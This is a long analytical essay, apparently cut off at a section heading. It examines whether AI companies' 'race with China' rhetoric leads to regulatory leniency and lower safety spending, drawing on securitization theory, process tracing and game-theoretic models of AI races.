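# How race rhetoric from AI companies shapes safety spending and regulatory outcomes

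## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

American AI companies often describe their work as a contest between nations, usually the United States and China. For example, on January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, the Washington Post ran a full-page advertisement with the words "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, paid for it. Scale sells the labelled data that other companies use to train AI models, and *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (Albergotti, 2025) put its value at $14 billion at the time.

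The advertisement pointed readers to a letter, which Scale AI also published on its website. Wang wrote in the letter that the country was in "a new kind of technological arms race" and made five requests. He wanted Washington to outspend China on deploying AI, and to move federal AI money from algorithms, which by his figures took about 90% of it, to computing power and data. He also asked for a review of regulations that affect the AI workforce, federal agencies that are "AI-ready" by 2027, cheaper energy, and government standards for testing the most advanced models. Some of this would plainly help Scale, which sells data. The testing standards, by contrast, would serve safety, though Wang told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

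A statement like this might change nothing if the president already agreed. But it could also steer public money towards Scale, weaken a proposed rule, reassure investors, or change how much risk engineers think they should take.

### Race rhetoric and three kinds of race

Race rhetoric is public or private argument that AI development is a contest between nations that one's own country must win. An executive who says Chinese models are improving is using race rhetoric only if they add that America must therefore win. A vow to beat a domestic competitor does not count. An argument can be race rhetoric whether or not it is true and whether or not the speaker believes it. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) was an early attempt to distinguish talk of a race from an actual race, and it described corner-cutting on safety as a possible result of either.

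"Race" can refer to a contest between states for wealth and influence, between companies for customers and capital, or between armed forces for better weapons. These contests call for different policies. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares the economic contest to securing oil and the military one to building nuclear weapons, and strict controls on who may use a model make most sense in the military case. The think tank CEPA rejects the military framing, arguing that AI is not a weapon in itself and that people usually talk of an arms race to press for spending or to criticize whoever is in office. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive work) is in practice between mostly American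 firms.

Wang's letter moves between all of these contests. The headline is about war, the first request is about government spending on adoption, and the energy request would help any American data center. Each contest needs its own evidence. A Chinese military program would not show that Chinese laboratories are racing to AGI, and OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other if China stopped developing AI.

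Several kinds of company make the race argument, and they want different things from it. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Chip makers such as Nvidia sell them processors and want to sell abroad too, which conflicts with export controls, the government limits on selling advanced technology to other countries. Defense technology firms such as Palantir sell AI to the military, and so does Scale. Investors such as Andreessen Horowitz back many of these companies and lobby in their own name. The companies address the argument to Congress, which writes federal law and can override state law (preemption); the White House, which issues executive orders and directs the agencies that buy AI; and the states, which can legislate where Congress has not.

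### The claim as a chain

The suspicion about race rhetoric comes down to four steps:

1. A firm argues that its country must win the AI race.
2. Its audience, meaning the officials, voters or investors whose agreement it needs, accepts the argument.
3. The firm receives regulatory leniency, government contracts or capital.
4. The firm's safety spending falls.

Regulatory leniency here means that a government blocks, weakens, delays or does not enforce a rule it had proposed or already had in force. Safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that a developer devotes to making its models safe and testing them.

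Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, states much of this claim in its strongest form. He argues that officials and companies use the language of national security to promote a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that the national security gained from extra speed outweighs any risk that oversight could reduce. But he mainly asks whether deregulation would deliver the security its supporters promise. Even if his answer is right, it doesn't show that company rhetoric caused the deregulation.

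Each step can fail. Officials sometimes hear the argument and reject it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites President Biden's 2021 order on competition. Technology firms had warned that breaking them up would help China, but the order answered the threat of foreign monopolies with more competition at home. Securitization theory, which studies how a claim of threat comes to justify setting ordinary rules aside, is largely about when audiences accept such claims. Benefits to a firm also don't necessarily lower its safety spending. Leniency removes a reason to test, but a contract or an investment brings in money, and the firm could spend some of it on safety. Even if each of the last three steps followed from the one before it seven times in ten, the whole chain would be completed only about one time in three.

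Race rhetoric could also lower safety spending without any favorable treatment from Washington. If a developer's own staff believe that losing to China would be a catastrophe, they may cut testing time themselves. Safety practices and regulation could therefore weaken separately. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns of a "race to the bottom" in both.

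### Rival explanations

Suppose a company makes the AI race argument, a proposed rule fails, and the company's safety spending drops. At least five explanations other than the argument's influence could fit some or all of these facts.

Wang may believe what he says. According to Albergotti, he grew up in Los Alamos, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory, and he had long warned about Chinese AI. Albergotti thinks it a "huge mistake" to dismiss proposals like Wang's as self-interested hype. Sincerity would weaken a charge of manipulation, but the argument could still persuade a senator. Sincerity also makes the shorter route more likely, since someone who believes the warning has a reason to hurry.

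Another possible explanation is that the rivalry is real and officials are responding to China itself. Abiri cites figures in which the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, which could worry a legislator without any race rhetoric from AI companies. This explanation is strong for competition in trade and industry but weaker for a race to superintelligence, because Chinese models can be close behind American ones without Beijing pursuing superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article by a co-author of Ó hÉigeartaigh's, notes that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It also compares the roughly $2 billion raised by Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer, with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October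 2026, likewise think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

Officials may also have held the view first, and companies may have copied them. Transformer quotes Axios reporters as saying that "every background conversation" with Biden's senior staff came back to China. A firm that wants something from such people will naturally put its request in those terms, and Wang said of the incoming Trump team, "They're listening." It may be impossible to say clearly who said it first, because officials and firms were never two separate groups. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up. As the AI Now Institute recounts, he then chaired a privately funded successor with the same stated goals.

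Money and personal ties could also explain regulatory outcomes. Companies that talk about China also hire lobbyists and make donations, and Transformer lists gifts of $1 million each to Trump's inauguration fund from Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, among others. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's top AI appointees, is a former managing director at Scale. If this kind of access produced the outcomes, China may have been only the reason people gave in public.

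Finally, commercial rivalry alone could have led companies to cut safety work. A developer that fears losing customers to another American developer has a motive to shorten its tests whether or not anyone mentions China. Rivalry would explain only the last step of the chain, the cut in safety work, and not the political steps before it.

Several of these explanations could be true together. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011), a guide to causal reasoning in political science, treated rival explanations as mutually exclusive. In a 2019 addendum, Collier accepted Sherry Zaks's point that rivals can also coincide or include one another. A sincere executive, a real competitor and a large donation may all push a decision the same way, so researchers need to measure how much the race argument added.

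### Telling the explanations apart

Several good things happened to Scale after its advertisement. A month later, Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) reported a deal between Scale and the government of Qatar. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta made a deal with Scale in June, similar to earlier deals in which Microsoft, Amazon and Google had acquired talent without buying a company outright. In July, the White House published its AI Action Plan. In a blog post, *The U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025), Scale AI welcomed the fact that many of the plan's pillars "closely reflect" recommendations it had submitted.

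None of this shows that the advertisement helped. A plea that America should win seems unlikely to have persuaded Qatar. Meta had commercial reasons to want Wang and his company. OpenAI and Google had also sent the White House recommendations, so the plan's contents may have come from them, or from officials who already wanted the same things. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Department of Defense in 2022, more than two years before the advertisement ran.

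Two things are correlated when they tend to occur together. Confounding occurs when a third thing influences both, so that they move together even if neither affects the other. In an invented example of how this can mislead, two developers, Alder and Birch, each devote 10% of their computing power to safety. Alder's chief executive campaigns against a testing bill, arguing that China will win if it passes, while Birch stays silent. The legislature drops the bill. A year later, Alder devotes 5% to safety and Birch 8%.

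Alder fell by five points, and Birch fell by two without campaigning. If Birch's fall shows what would have happened to Alder anyway, three of Alder's five points are left to attribute to the campaign. This holds only if nothing else changed for Alder alone. Suppose a competitor had just taken Alder's biggest customer. The loss could have led Alder both to seek political help and to cut its testing, in which case the three points would have a commercial cause.

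The comparison can also understate the campaign's effect, because the bill's failure freed Birch from testing too. If Alder's campaign killed the bill and Birch cut its testing as a result, then Birch's two points are part of the campaign's effect and should not be subtracted. This is a serious problem for AI policy, where a weakened law usually benefits every developer, including those that never asked for it.

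Process tracing avoids comparing firms. The researcher studies one case, works out what evidence each step of a causal story should have left, and looks for it. Collier describes four tests, which differ in how much passing or failing them proves. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Test | Evidence found | Evidence absent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Explanation slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | An official repeats a company's phrase about China |
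| Hoop | Explanation survives | Explanation fails | The argument reached the official before the decision |
| Smoking gun | Explanation confirmed | Somewhat less plausible | A dated memo records that the argument changed the official's mind |
| Doubly decisive | Explanation confirmed, rivals eliminated | Explanation fails | Records show the change of mind and rule out money and other pressures |

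In politics, a single piece of evidence rarely confirms one explanation and rules out the others, so researchers usually have to build this "doubly decisive" test from several weaker ones.

In May 2026, for example, Trump was due to sign an executive order under which developers could voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March, had telephoned him that morning, reportedly concerned that voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. One source said instead that Trump "just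 hates regulation." Sources for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not attend.

The race explanation passes a hoop test because the argument apparently reached Trump before he acted, though the sources for that are anonymous. His own remark is a straw in the wind, since politicians do not always give their real reasons. The executives' absence might explain a delay, but not why he said he disliked the order's contents. A smoking gun would be a record that Trump intended to sign until he heard about China, and none of these accounts contains one. The industry was divided over the order. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also called Trump to oppose it, while Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support. The White House released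 a version of the order on June 2, so how lenient the outcome was depends on how the text changed in those twelve days.

Phone calls also illustrate the method's main weakness. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, warns that private lobbying leaves gaps in the causal chain, which researchers can mistake for evidence that there was no influence. Interviews fill these gaps badly, because lobbyists and officials both have reasons to misstate how much influence there was. Dür adds that researchers need to check public opinion, since a group can look powerful when it merely wants what voters want. That objection has little force in the May case. Kahn cites a poll, published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, in which 79% of Republican voters favored government testing of models before release. Even a much lower figure would not suggest that voters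 were demanding the delay.

The simplest alternative to process tracing is to compare what a firm wanted with what it got, which political scientists call preference attainment. Scale's blog post on the Action Plan is evidence of this kind, which cannot show whether a firm persuaded the government or just happened to agree with it. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a study of interest groups in eight European political systems, includes organizations that hardly lobby, to see how far they reach their goals anyway. A company too important to offend may get its way without saying anything. Dür points out that, conversely, a company that argues loudly and still ends up with a new rule may have prevented a stricter one.

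## Securitization theory: how naming a threat changes the rules

A company that warns officials about losing to China gains nothing from them unless they accept the warning. Securitization theory tries to explain when people accept claims like this and what governments can then do. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard version in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* quotes their description of securitization as a move that "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game".

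### From a claim to an exceptional measure

Securitization starts when a speaker, called the securitizing actor, claims that some danger threatens the survival of something a community values. The valued thing is the referent object (often the state), and the claim is a securitizing move. The move is only an attempt at securitization unless an audience accepts the claim. If the audience accepts it, officials can justify steps that people would normally resist, such as acting in secret or bypassing the usual procedures.

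Securitization theory draws on the philosophical idea of a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something, as a promise does. Calling an issue a matter of security can change what officials may do about it, whether or not the threat is real. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), gives the example of George W. Bush, who convinced a majority of Americans that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction. The weapons did not exist, but the claim helped make a war possible.

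Researchers can therefore study whether the race argument worked without first settling how close China is. But they can't use the theory to tell a false alarm from a justified one. They also need evidence about the danger to show threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as larger or nearer than the available evidence supports.

### Audience and context

The Copenhagen School said little about how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. The claim had to gain "enough resonance" to make emergency measures possible, but Balzacq and colleagues object that nobody knows how to measure that. Jackson, whom they discuss, suggested treating a change in policy as the sign of acceptance. For AI this would be circular, because any dropped bill would count as proof that legislators accepted the race argument, even if they dropped it for another reason.

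Paul Roe, whose work the review also covers, distinguishes an audience's moral support from a formal mandate such as a vote. Tony Blair lacked the British public's moral support for invading Iraq in 2003, but Parliament formally agreed and the invasion went ahead. Balzacq and colleagues recommend looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement allows someone to act. In AI policy this could be a majority in Congress or the head of an agency. In May 2026 it was Trump alone, who called off the signing of the order on model testing.

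Balzacq amends the theory by arguing that the same words succeed or fail depending on where someone says them, who that person is and what the listeners already believe. The Copenhagen School sometimes wrote as if the word "security" had power in itself. A phone call to a president, for example, is a different setting from a public hearing. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) notes that the 2017 National Security Strategy named China a "strategic competitor" and that both American parties have since adopted this view. An executive who warned about China in 2025 was therefore speaking to people who were already worried, which made the warning more likely to succeed.

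### The Paris School and routine practice

A group of scholars sometimes called the Paris School, including Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans, pay less attention to speeches than to the daily work of police officers, border guards and intelligence officers, and the databases and forms they use. Bigo argues that these professionals came to handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking as parts of a single security problem, which pushed aside other ways of seeing them, such as in terms of social inequality. Basaran found that governments often use ordinary laws to create seemingly exceptional places, such as waiting zones inside airports. Balzacq and colleagues conclude that exceptional measures are a poor test of whether securitization has occurred.

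On this view, the race argument could take effect without a vote or an emergency. An agency might rewrite its purchasing rules, or officials might tell a testing office to study Chinese models before American ones. A researcher looking only for dramatic measures would miss these changes. However, if any routine with a security purpose counts as securitization, it is hard to say what would not count.

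### A company asks for relief

Scale AI's January 2025 letter to Trump, which included a request to review regulations affecting the AI workforce, can be compared with the Copenhagen account.

| Element | In Scale AI's letter |
|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Alexandr Wang |
| Referent object | American leadership in AI |
| Threat | Defeat by China in a "technological arms race" |
| Audience | The president, and readers of the newspaper advertisement |
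| Measures | More spending on AI, a review of regulations, cheaper energy, testing standards |

The theory only partly fits Wang's rhetoric. He used the language of war, but governments order reviews and change budgets every year without an emergency. He also described a threat to America's lead, which is not obviously the same as a threat to its survival. The researchers He and Heeks draw a similar distinction between phrases. "AI race" and "AI competition" can describe ordinary rivalry, while "AI arms race" and "AI cold war" present the other country as a threat grave enough to justify exceptional measures. By the strict Copenhagen standard, much race rhetoric is ordinary lobbying that uses security language.

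Relief from regulation is also an unusual kind of exceptional measure. In the textbook cases the state gains powers, such as surveillance or detention, but here it gives up a power over a company, a trade that Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This relief is harder to trace because a rule that nobody wrote, unlike a surveillance program, has no budget or legal basis.

### Can a company be the securitizing actor?

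Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", and he seems to have meant holders of state power. A company cannot suspend a law, but whoever declares a threat doesn't have to be the one who acts on it, since the audience's agreement can empower another authority. Wang made a securitizing move when he addressed the president in a national newspaper, even though only officials could grant his requests.

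Other cases are less clear. The National Security Commission on AI was an official body that reported to Congress and the president, but critics often treat its 2021 report as the position of large technology firms because Eric Schmidt chaired the commission. The 1998 book also describes "functional actors", who influence security decisions without themselves calling for anyone's protection. A company that only briefs an agency on what Chinese models can do would fit that description.

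Mügge (2023), in *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation*, argues that governments can eventually learn how most technologies work, but that AI changes so quickly that its developers will always know more. Officials may not even know how much expertise they need. As long as the story about security sounds plausible, Mügge thinks, this leaves more room for regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry instead of the public. If this is right, companies will influence officials more through the estimates and technical claims officials rely on than through the slogans they repeat.

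There is less direct evidence that firms use the argument in this way than the number of people asserting it suggests. He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications that discuss the phrase "AI cold war", along with major policy documents, and traced the phrase to an October 2018 article in Wired. Many of the critics they cover think that American technology firms promote the idea to avoid regulation and obtain public money. But the review collects what scholars have argued, and some only raised the possibility. Bryson and Malikova, for instance, wondered whether some people who claimed there was an AI cold war intended to disrupt new regulation. Others thought the speakers were partly sincere. The related charge of exaggeration has held up only partly. One critic counted 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, but in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that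 performed about as well as some leading American systems.

Zeng, another scholar in the review, argues that China's central government itself securitizes AI to mobilize local governments, companies and the public. A state can evidently do this without companies leading, which gives some support to the idea that American officials might have reached their view of China without companies' help.

### Protecting humanity or the nation

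A speaker can also say that AI threatens everyone. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) revisited their earlier claim that states and similar groups dominate security politics. Such groups can easily present each other as threats, while a danger to the whole world has no obvious audience. They used "macrosecuritization" for securitization on a larger scale than the state, in which people treat many smaller dangers as part of one larger danger, as they did during the Cold War. In debates about AI, the larger referent object is usually humanity. For example, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

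Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, asked in his doctoral dissertation why states so often fail to act on dangers to humanity as a whole. *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reproduces the abstract. Sears compared three historical cases: attempts at international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. In each he looked at which account of security prevailed among the great powers, one about protecting humanity or one about protecting the nation. He explained the result by three conditions:

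- how stable the distribution of power between states was
- how much power domestic actors had over the state's audiences, and what those actors wanted
- what political leaders believed about the threats

Sears found that agreement or rivalry among the great powers was central. Where the national account prevailed, states feared each other more than the shared danger and did too little to reduce it. In his explanation, companies would be domestic actors with an interest in which account prevails.

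The atomic case shows both the strength of this argument and a difficulty with it. The Baruch Plan of 1946 proposed an international authority to police atomic energy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States offered to eliminate its own bombs once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build one. The Soviet Union, which was close to having a bomb, opposed the plan in the UN Security Council. Rivalry plainly mattered, but the order of the steps would also have preserved the American monopoly until every other state had given up the means to build a bomb, so Stalin had a reason to refuse however anyone described the danger.

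Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, explain the same negotiations by arguing that working within a system of sovereign states inclines policymakers to treat nuclear weapons and climate change as things humanity can live with indefinitely. An official who believes this has little reason to accept drastic measures, even without fearing a rival. The biological weapons case also complicates Sears's argument. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that states first dismantled their programs for national security reasons and only later negotiated the convention. The United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and the world became safer as a result. Sears's study has only three cases and three conditions, so it is better evidence of a tendency than of a rule.

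Putting humanity first has risks of its own. In *Existential security*, a critique of Sears's earlier work, Hobson and Corry (2023) warn that powerful states could pursue their own interests in humanity's name. They also think the exceptional powers associated with national security could spread to the whole planet, for example as global surveillance.

### Futerman, Aschenbrenner and the reply about incentives

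Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, argued in his long 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a matter of national security and that the United States must develop it first. Gideon Futerman, who writes about existential risk, drew on Sears's findings to criticize the essay. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he found only one that clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China.

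Futerman mainly objects that Aschenbrenner was helping to create the race he described. Once officials believe national survival depends on being first, they will find it hard to slow down, even with a comfortable lead. A pause or a joint international project would then look like surrender. Futerman also thinks Aschenbrenner argues in a circle, rejecting a pause because there is a race and supporting racing because a pause won't work.

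Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also classify the essay as national securitization, but they thank Futerman for comments on their article, so their judgment is not fully independent.

One reader replied that Futerman had treated a problem of incentives as a choice between stories. Aschenbrenner had argued that a treaty would be unstable because being a few months behind could mean being behind forever, so each side would be tempted to break out of it and would fear the other was about to. Changing the vocabulary, the reader objected, would not remove that temptation. Futerman answered that the instability depends on a particular view of how states behave, and that a treaty is not the only alternative to a race, since governments could also regulate AI as they do most technologies, without treating it as a question of survival.

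Both sides have a point, because governments act on what they believe their incentives to be. A government can't observe what a six-month lead in superintelligence would be worth, and it may misjudge how far along its rival is. During the Cold War, American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and both turned out to be fictional. Persuasion matters most under this kind of uncertainty. But if a short lead were decisive and both governments knew it, a different narrative would probably not stop them from racing. Sears's conditions include the distribution of power as well as leaders' beliefs, so his study allows a role for both incentives and narratives.

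### Security aims inside regulation

The main worry so far has been that security talk removes rules, but Mügge argues that it can also put "more security in regulation". Officials who once wrote technology rules to protect consumers or help trade begin to ask how each rule affects national power. They may then tighten procurement rules or export controls, share less knowledge with rivals and align their standards with those of military allies.

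His example is the European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal. The European Commission had deliberately left military AI out. Security concerns came in anyway, through exceptions that would let police use facial recognition in public spaces and through pressure to join an American-led alliance against China. Mügge thought such an alliance would stifle the EU's attempt to regulate AI in its own way. It would also have meant extensive regulatory cooperation with the United States. A company that uses the race argument to escape one rule may therefore become subject to another.

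Whether security talk adds or removes rules may depend on the kind of talk. In the Colombian journal *Revista de Estudios Sociales*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 American texts from government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the media. They coded passages by theme and distinguished three ways of talking about AI.

| Way of talking | How it presents AI | What it justifies | Example |
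|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | An adversary could use it to cause direct harm | Exceptional measures, including secrecy | The National Security Commission on AI's 2019 interim report |
| Risk | Conditions could lead to harm later | Precaution and safety margins | Biden's 2023 executive order on AI |
| Ordinary politics | A subject that governments can manage | Trade-offs with other goals | A 2024 State Department statement |

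Militarization made up 10.67% of the coded passages in the commission's report and 1.60% of those in Biden's order, while regulation made up 3.34% of the passages in the report and 20.32% in the order. The commission's report contained 696 references to China. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that an institution's mandate shapes how it talks. They suggest the party in power may too, but consider the evidence for that inconclusive. Their sample is small and contains no lobbying by AI companies. Counting themes also can't show whether a text changed anyone's mind.

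They argue that a national framing can sometimes protect everyone. If Washington made developers guard their models against Chinese theft, the same protections would also keep those models from terrorists. If it required safeguards against biological weapons for the sake of American security, other countries would benefit too. In their view, the danger a speaker identifies matters more than whether the speaker speaks of protecting the nation or humanity. Officials have a reason to restrict a dangerous capability when the capability itself is treated as the threat, but they have a reason to hurry when the threat is a rival getting it first.

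### Predictions and failed securitization

These arguments imply different things about AI policy, and evidence could count against each of them:

- If companies are persuading officials, those officials should adopt the companies' reasons after hearing them, and the ones without a settled view of China should change the most.
- The Copenhagen account predicts visible breaks with procedure, such as emergency powers or skipped consultations. The Paris School would expect quieter changes to mandates, staffing and purchasing.
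- If Mügge is right, security requirements should multiply even where other rules weaken, sometimes for the same company.
- Sears's findings suggest that officials who adopt a national framing will become less willing to cooperate with China, even on shared dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would expect exceptions where officials fear the technology itself.
- If incentives matter much more than narratives, policy should follow changes in what each country can build, and new rhetoric without such changes should have little effect.

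A securitizing move fails when a company presents its claim to an audience that could grant its request, and the audience considers the claim but still keeps or passes a rule the company opposes. Public disapproval alone doesn't make the move a failure, as Blair's case shows. Legislators may also drop a bill because they ran out of time or in response to donations, so a dropped bill doesn't necessarily mean the move succeeded.

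Officials can also accept the threat and reject the remedy, as Biden did in the 2021 order on competition. A senator could agree that America must beat China and still vote for mandatory testing, perhaps because unreliable models would not help America win. The company that wanted relief would then have failed, even though its language had spread.

Failures like these are easy to overlook. Balzacq and colleagues note that research on securitization has concentrated on successful cases, and Uchaev and Kvartalnov make the same complaint. A study that started with weakened AI rules and searched for earlier mentions of China would repeat the mistake. To avoid this, it would also have to include the rules that companies opposed on the same grounds but governments adopted anyway.

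## Formal models of how a race affects safety investment

Futerman and his critic disagreed about whether incentives or stories make countries race. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe these incentives precisely. It can also show where a story would change them, because players in these models act on their beliefs about the prize, the danger and each other.

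Much of the formal work on AI races starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman that became a journal article in 2016.

### Capability, safety and enmity

In one model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

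Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The teams' choices settle at a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader's safety level then follows in three steps:

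1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going just below s − Δ, since it has to make up the gap by taking more risk.
2. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s.
3. The second team therefore holds back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least e.

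In another example with the invented developers Alder and Birch, Alder has a capability of 0.9 and Birch 0.7, so Δ is 0.2. At a low enmity of 0.25, Alder chooses a safety level of 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. At a high enmity of 0.8, Alder's safety level falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%. If Alder had kept its safety level at 0.8 despite the higher enmity, Birch could have won by cutting its own to just under 0.6. Birch would value winning this way at nearly 0.6 and letting Alder win at only 0.16.

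### Where rhetoric could enter

Race rhetoric could raise enmity directly, by making a rival's victory seem worse. It could also raise enmity indirectly, by making winning seem more valuable. Suppose both teams come to believe that winning is worth 50% more, while their views of a rival's success and of a disaster stay the same. Relative to the new value of winning, the value of a rival's success falls from 0.75 to 0.5, so enmity rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Rhetoric could also make the rival seem stronger. If Alder thinks Birch's capability is 0.8, it believes its lead has halved and cuts its safety by half.

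| Change | Alder's safety, starting from low enmity (0.25) | Alder's safety, starting from high enmity (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 25% |
| Enmity rises by 0.1 | 57% | 22% |
| Winning seems worth 50% more | 40% | 23% |
| Birch seems stronger by 0.1 | 40% | 12.5% |

Every change lowers safety, but the first two barely lower it when enmity is already high. American officials were already worried about China by 2025, so one more speech about the stakes may have changed little. A claim that China had almost caught up could still have mattered, because a smaller perceived lead halves safety in both columns. If the claim were false, Alder would have taken the extra risk unnecessarily, because it would have won anyway.

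Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the three steps above use only the second team's. If Alder alone became more hostile, its safety would not change, because that depends on how much risk Birch would accept to stop it. If American developers are ahead, their rhetoric would therefore lower safety through enmity only if it made Chinese developers more hostile, or made the Americans believe the Chinese developers were more hostile. A team's own hostility matters when the team doesn't know how capable its rivals are.

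Rhetoric can also increase safety. If it makes disaster seem bad enough to double the gap between winning and disaster, enmity halves, and Alder's safety in the high-enmity case rises from 25% to 50%. Convincing Alder that its lead is twice as large has the same effect. Trump cited America's lead as a reason to delay the order on model testing, but in this model a larger lead allows the leader to be more careful.

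Sharing the prize also increases safety. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise by developers to donate much of any extremely large profits. If the winner gives away half, and the teams value donated money at 60% of money they keep, their formula reduces an enmity of 0.8 to 0.5, and Alder's safety rises from 25% to 40%. They also find that firms gain most from making the promise when the competition is most dangerous.

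### More information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means that skill matters more than cutting corners. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

- 0% if no team knows any capability, including its own
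- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if every team knows them all

A team that knows no team's capability, including its own, has to choose one safety level for every position it might be in. If it knows only its own capability, it cuts safety when that capability is low. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader cuts safety whenever the second team is close behind. This last case is usually more dangerous than the second, but the order can reverse when enmity between teams is low and skill matters little. The danger is never greater in the first case than in the other two.

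Estimates of how many months China trails the United States are this kind of information, so even accurate race rhetoric could make a race more dangerous.

### When regulating a race helps

Companies may copy what seems to work for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira et al., 2019) models a population of developers that do this. In each round of a race, a developer either follows safety procedures, which costs money and time, or skips them and works faster. Skipping them risks a setback that wipes out everything the developer has earned. Some developers always follow the procedures, some never do, and others follow them at first and then copy their rival's last move.

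If the finish is near, the final prize outweighs the earnings from each round. The effect of regulation then depends on the size of the risk. These are the results for developers that work 1.5 times as fast when they cut corners:

| Risk of a setback | What developers tend to do | What is best for them as a group | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Cut corners | Cut corners | Harmful, because it gives up the gains from speed |
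| 33% to 78% | Cut corners | Be safe | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Be safe | Be safe | Unnecessary |

The lower limit comes from comparing a population in which every developer is careful with one in which every developer cuts corners. If everyone cuts corners, the prize arrives 1.5 times as fast, but each developer keeps its share only if it avoids a setback. These effects cancel out when the risk of a setback is one in three. The upper limit is higher because a developer that cuts corners against a careful rival takes the whole prize instead of half. With more than two competitors, regulation helps over a wider range, and the range in which it is unnecessary disappears.

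If the race is long, ordinary earnings matter more than the prize, and most developers behave safely without being forced. At some levels of risk, they are more careful than is best for them as a group. Han and colleagues find that weaker monitoring would raise welfare in those cases.

Welfare in these results means the average payoff of the developers. Han and colleagues check what happens when all the competitors share a setback, but they don't count the effects on people outside the race. This omission matters because a company could cite the results against a safety law, and a risk worth taking for the developers might be terrible for everyone else.

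Rhetoric could also affect safety by changing how long developers expect the race to last. In one of the model's examples, the prize is worth 100 per round if the race lasts 100 rounds, compared with 4 from ordinary business. If the race lasts a million rounds, the prize is worth only 0.01 per round. Persuading developers that AGI is close could therefore lead most of them to cut corners when most would otherwise be careful. Han and colleagues say such rhetoric might strongly influence the race, but they leave this for later work.

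### How much speed comes from competition

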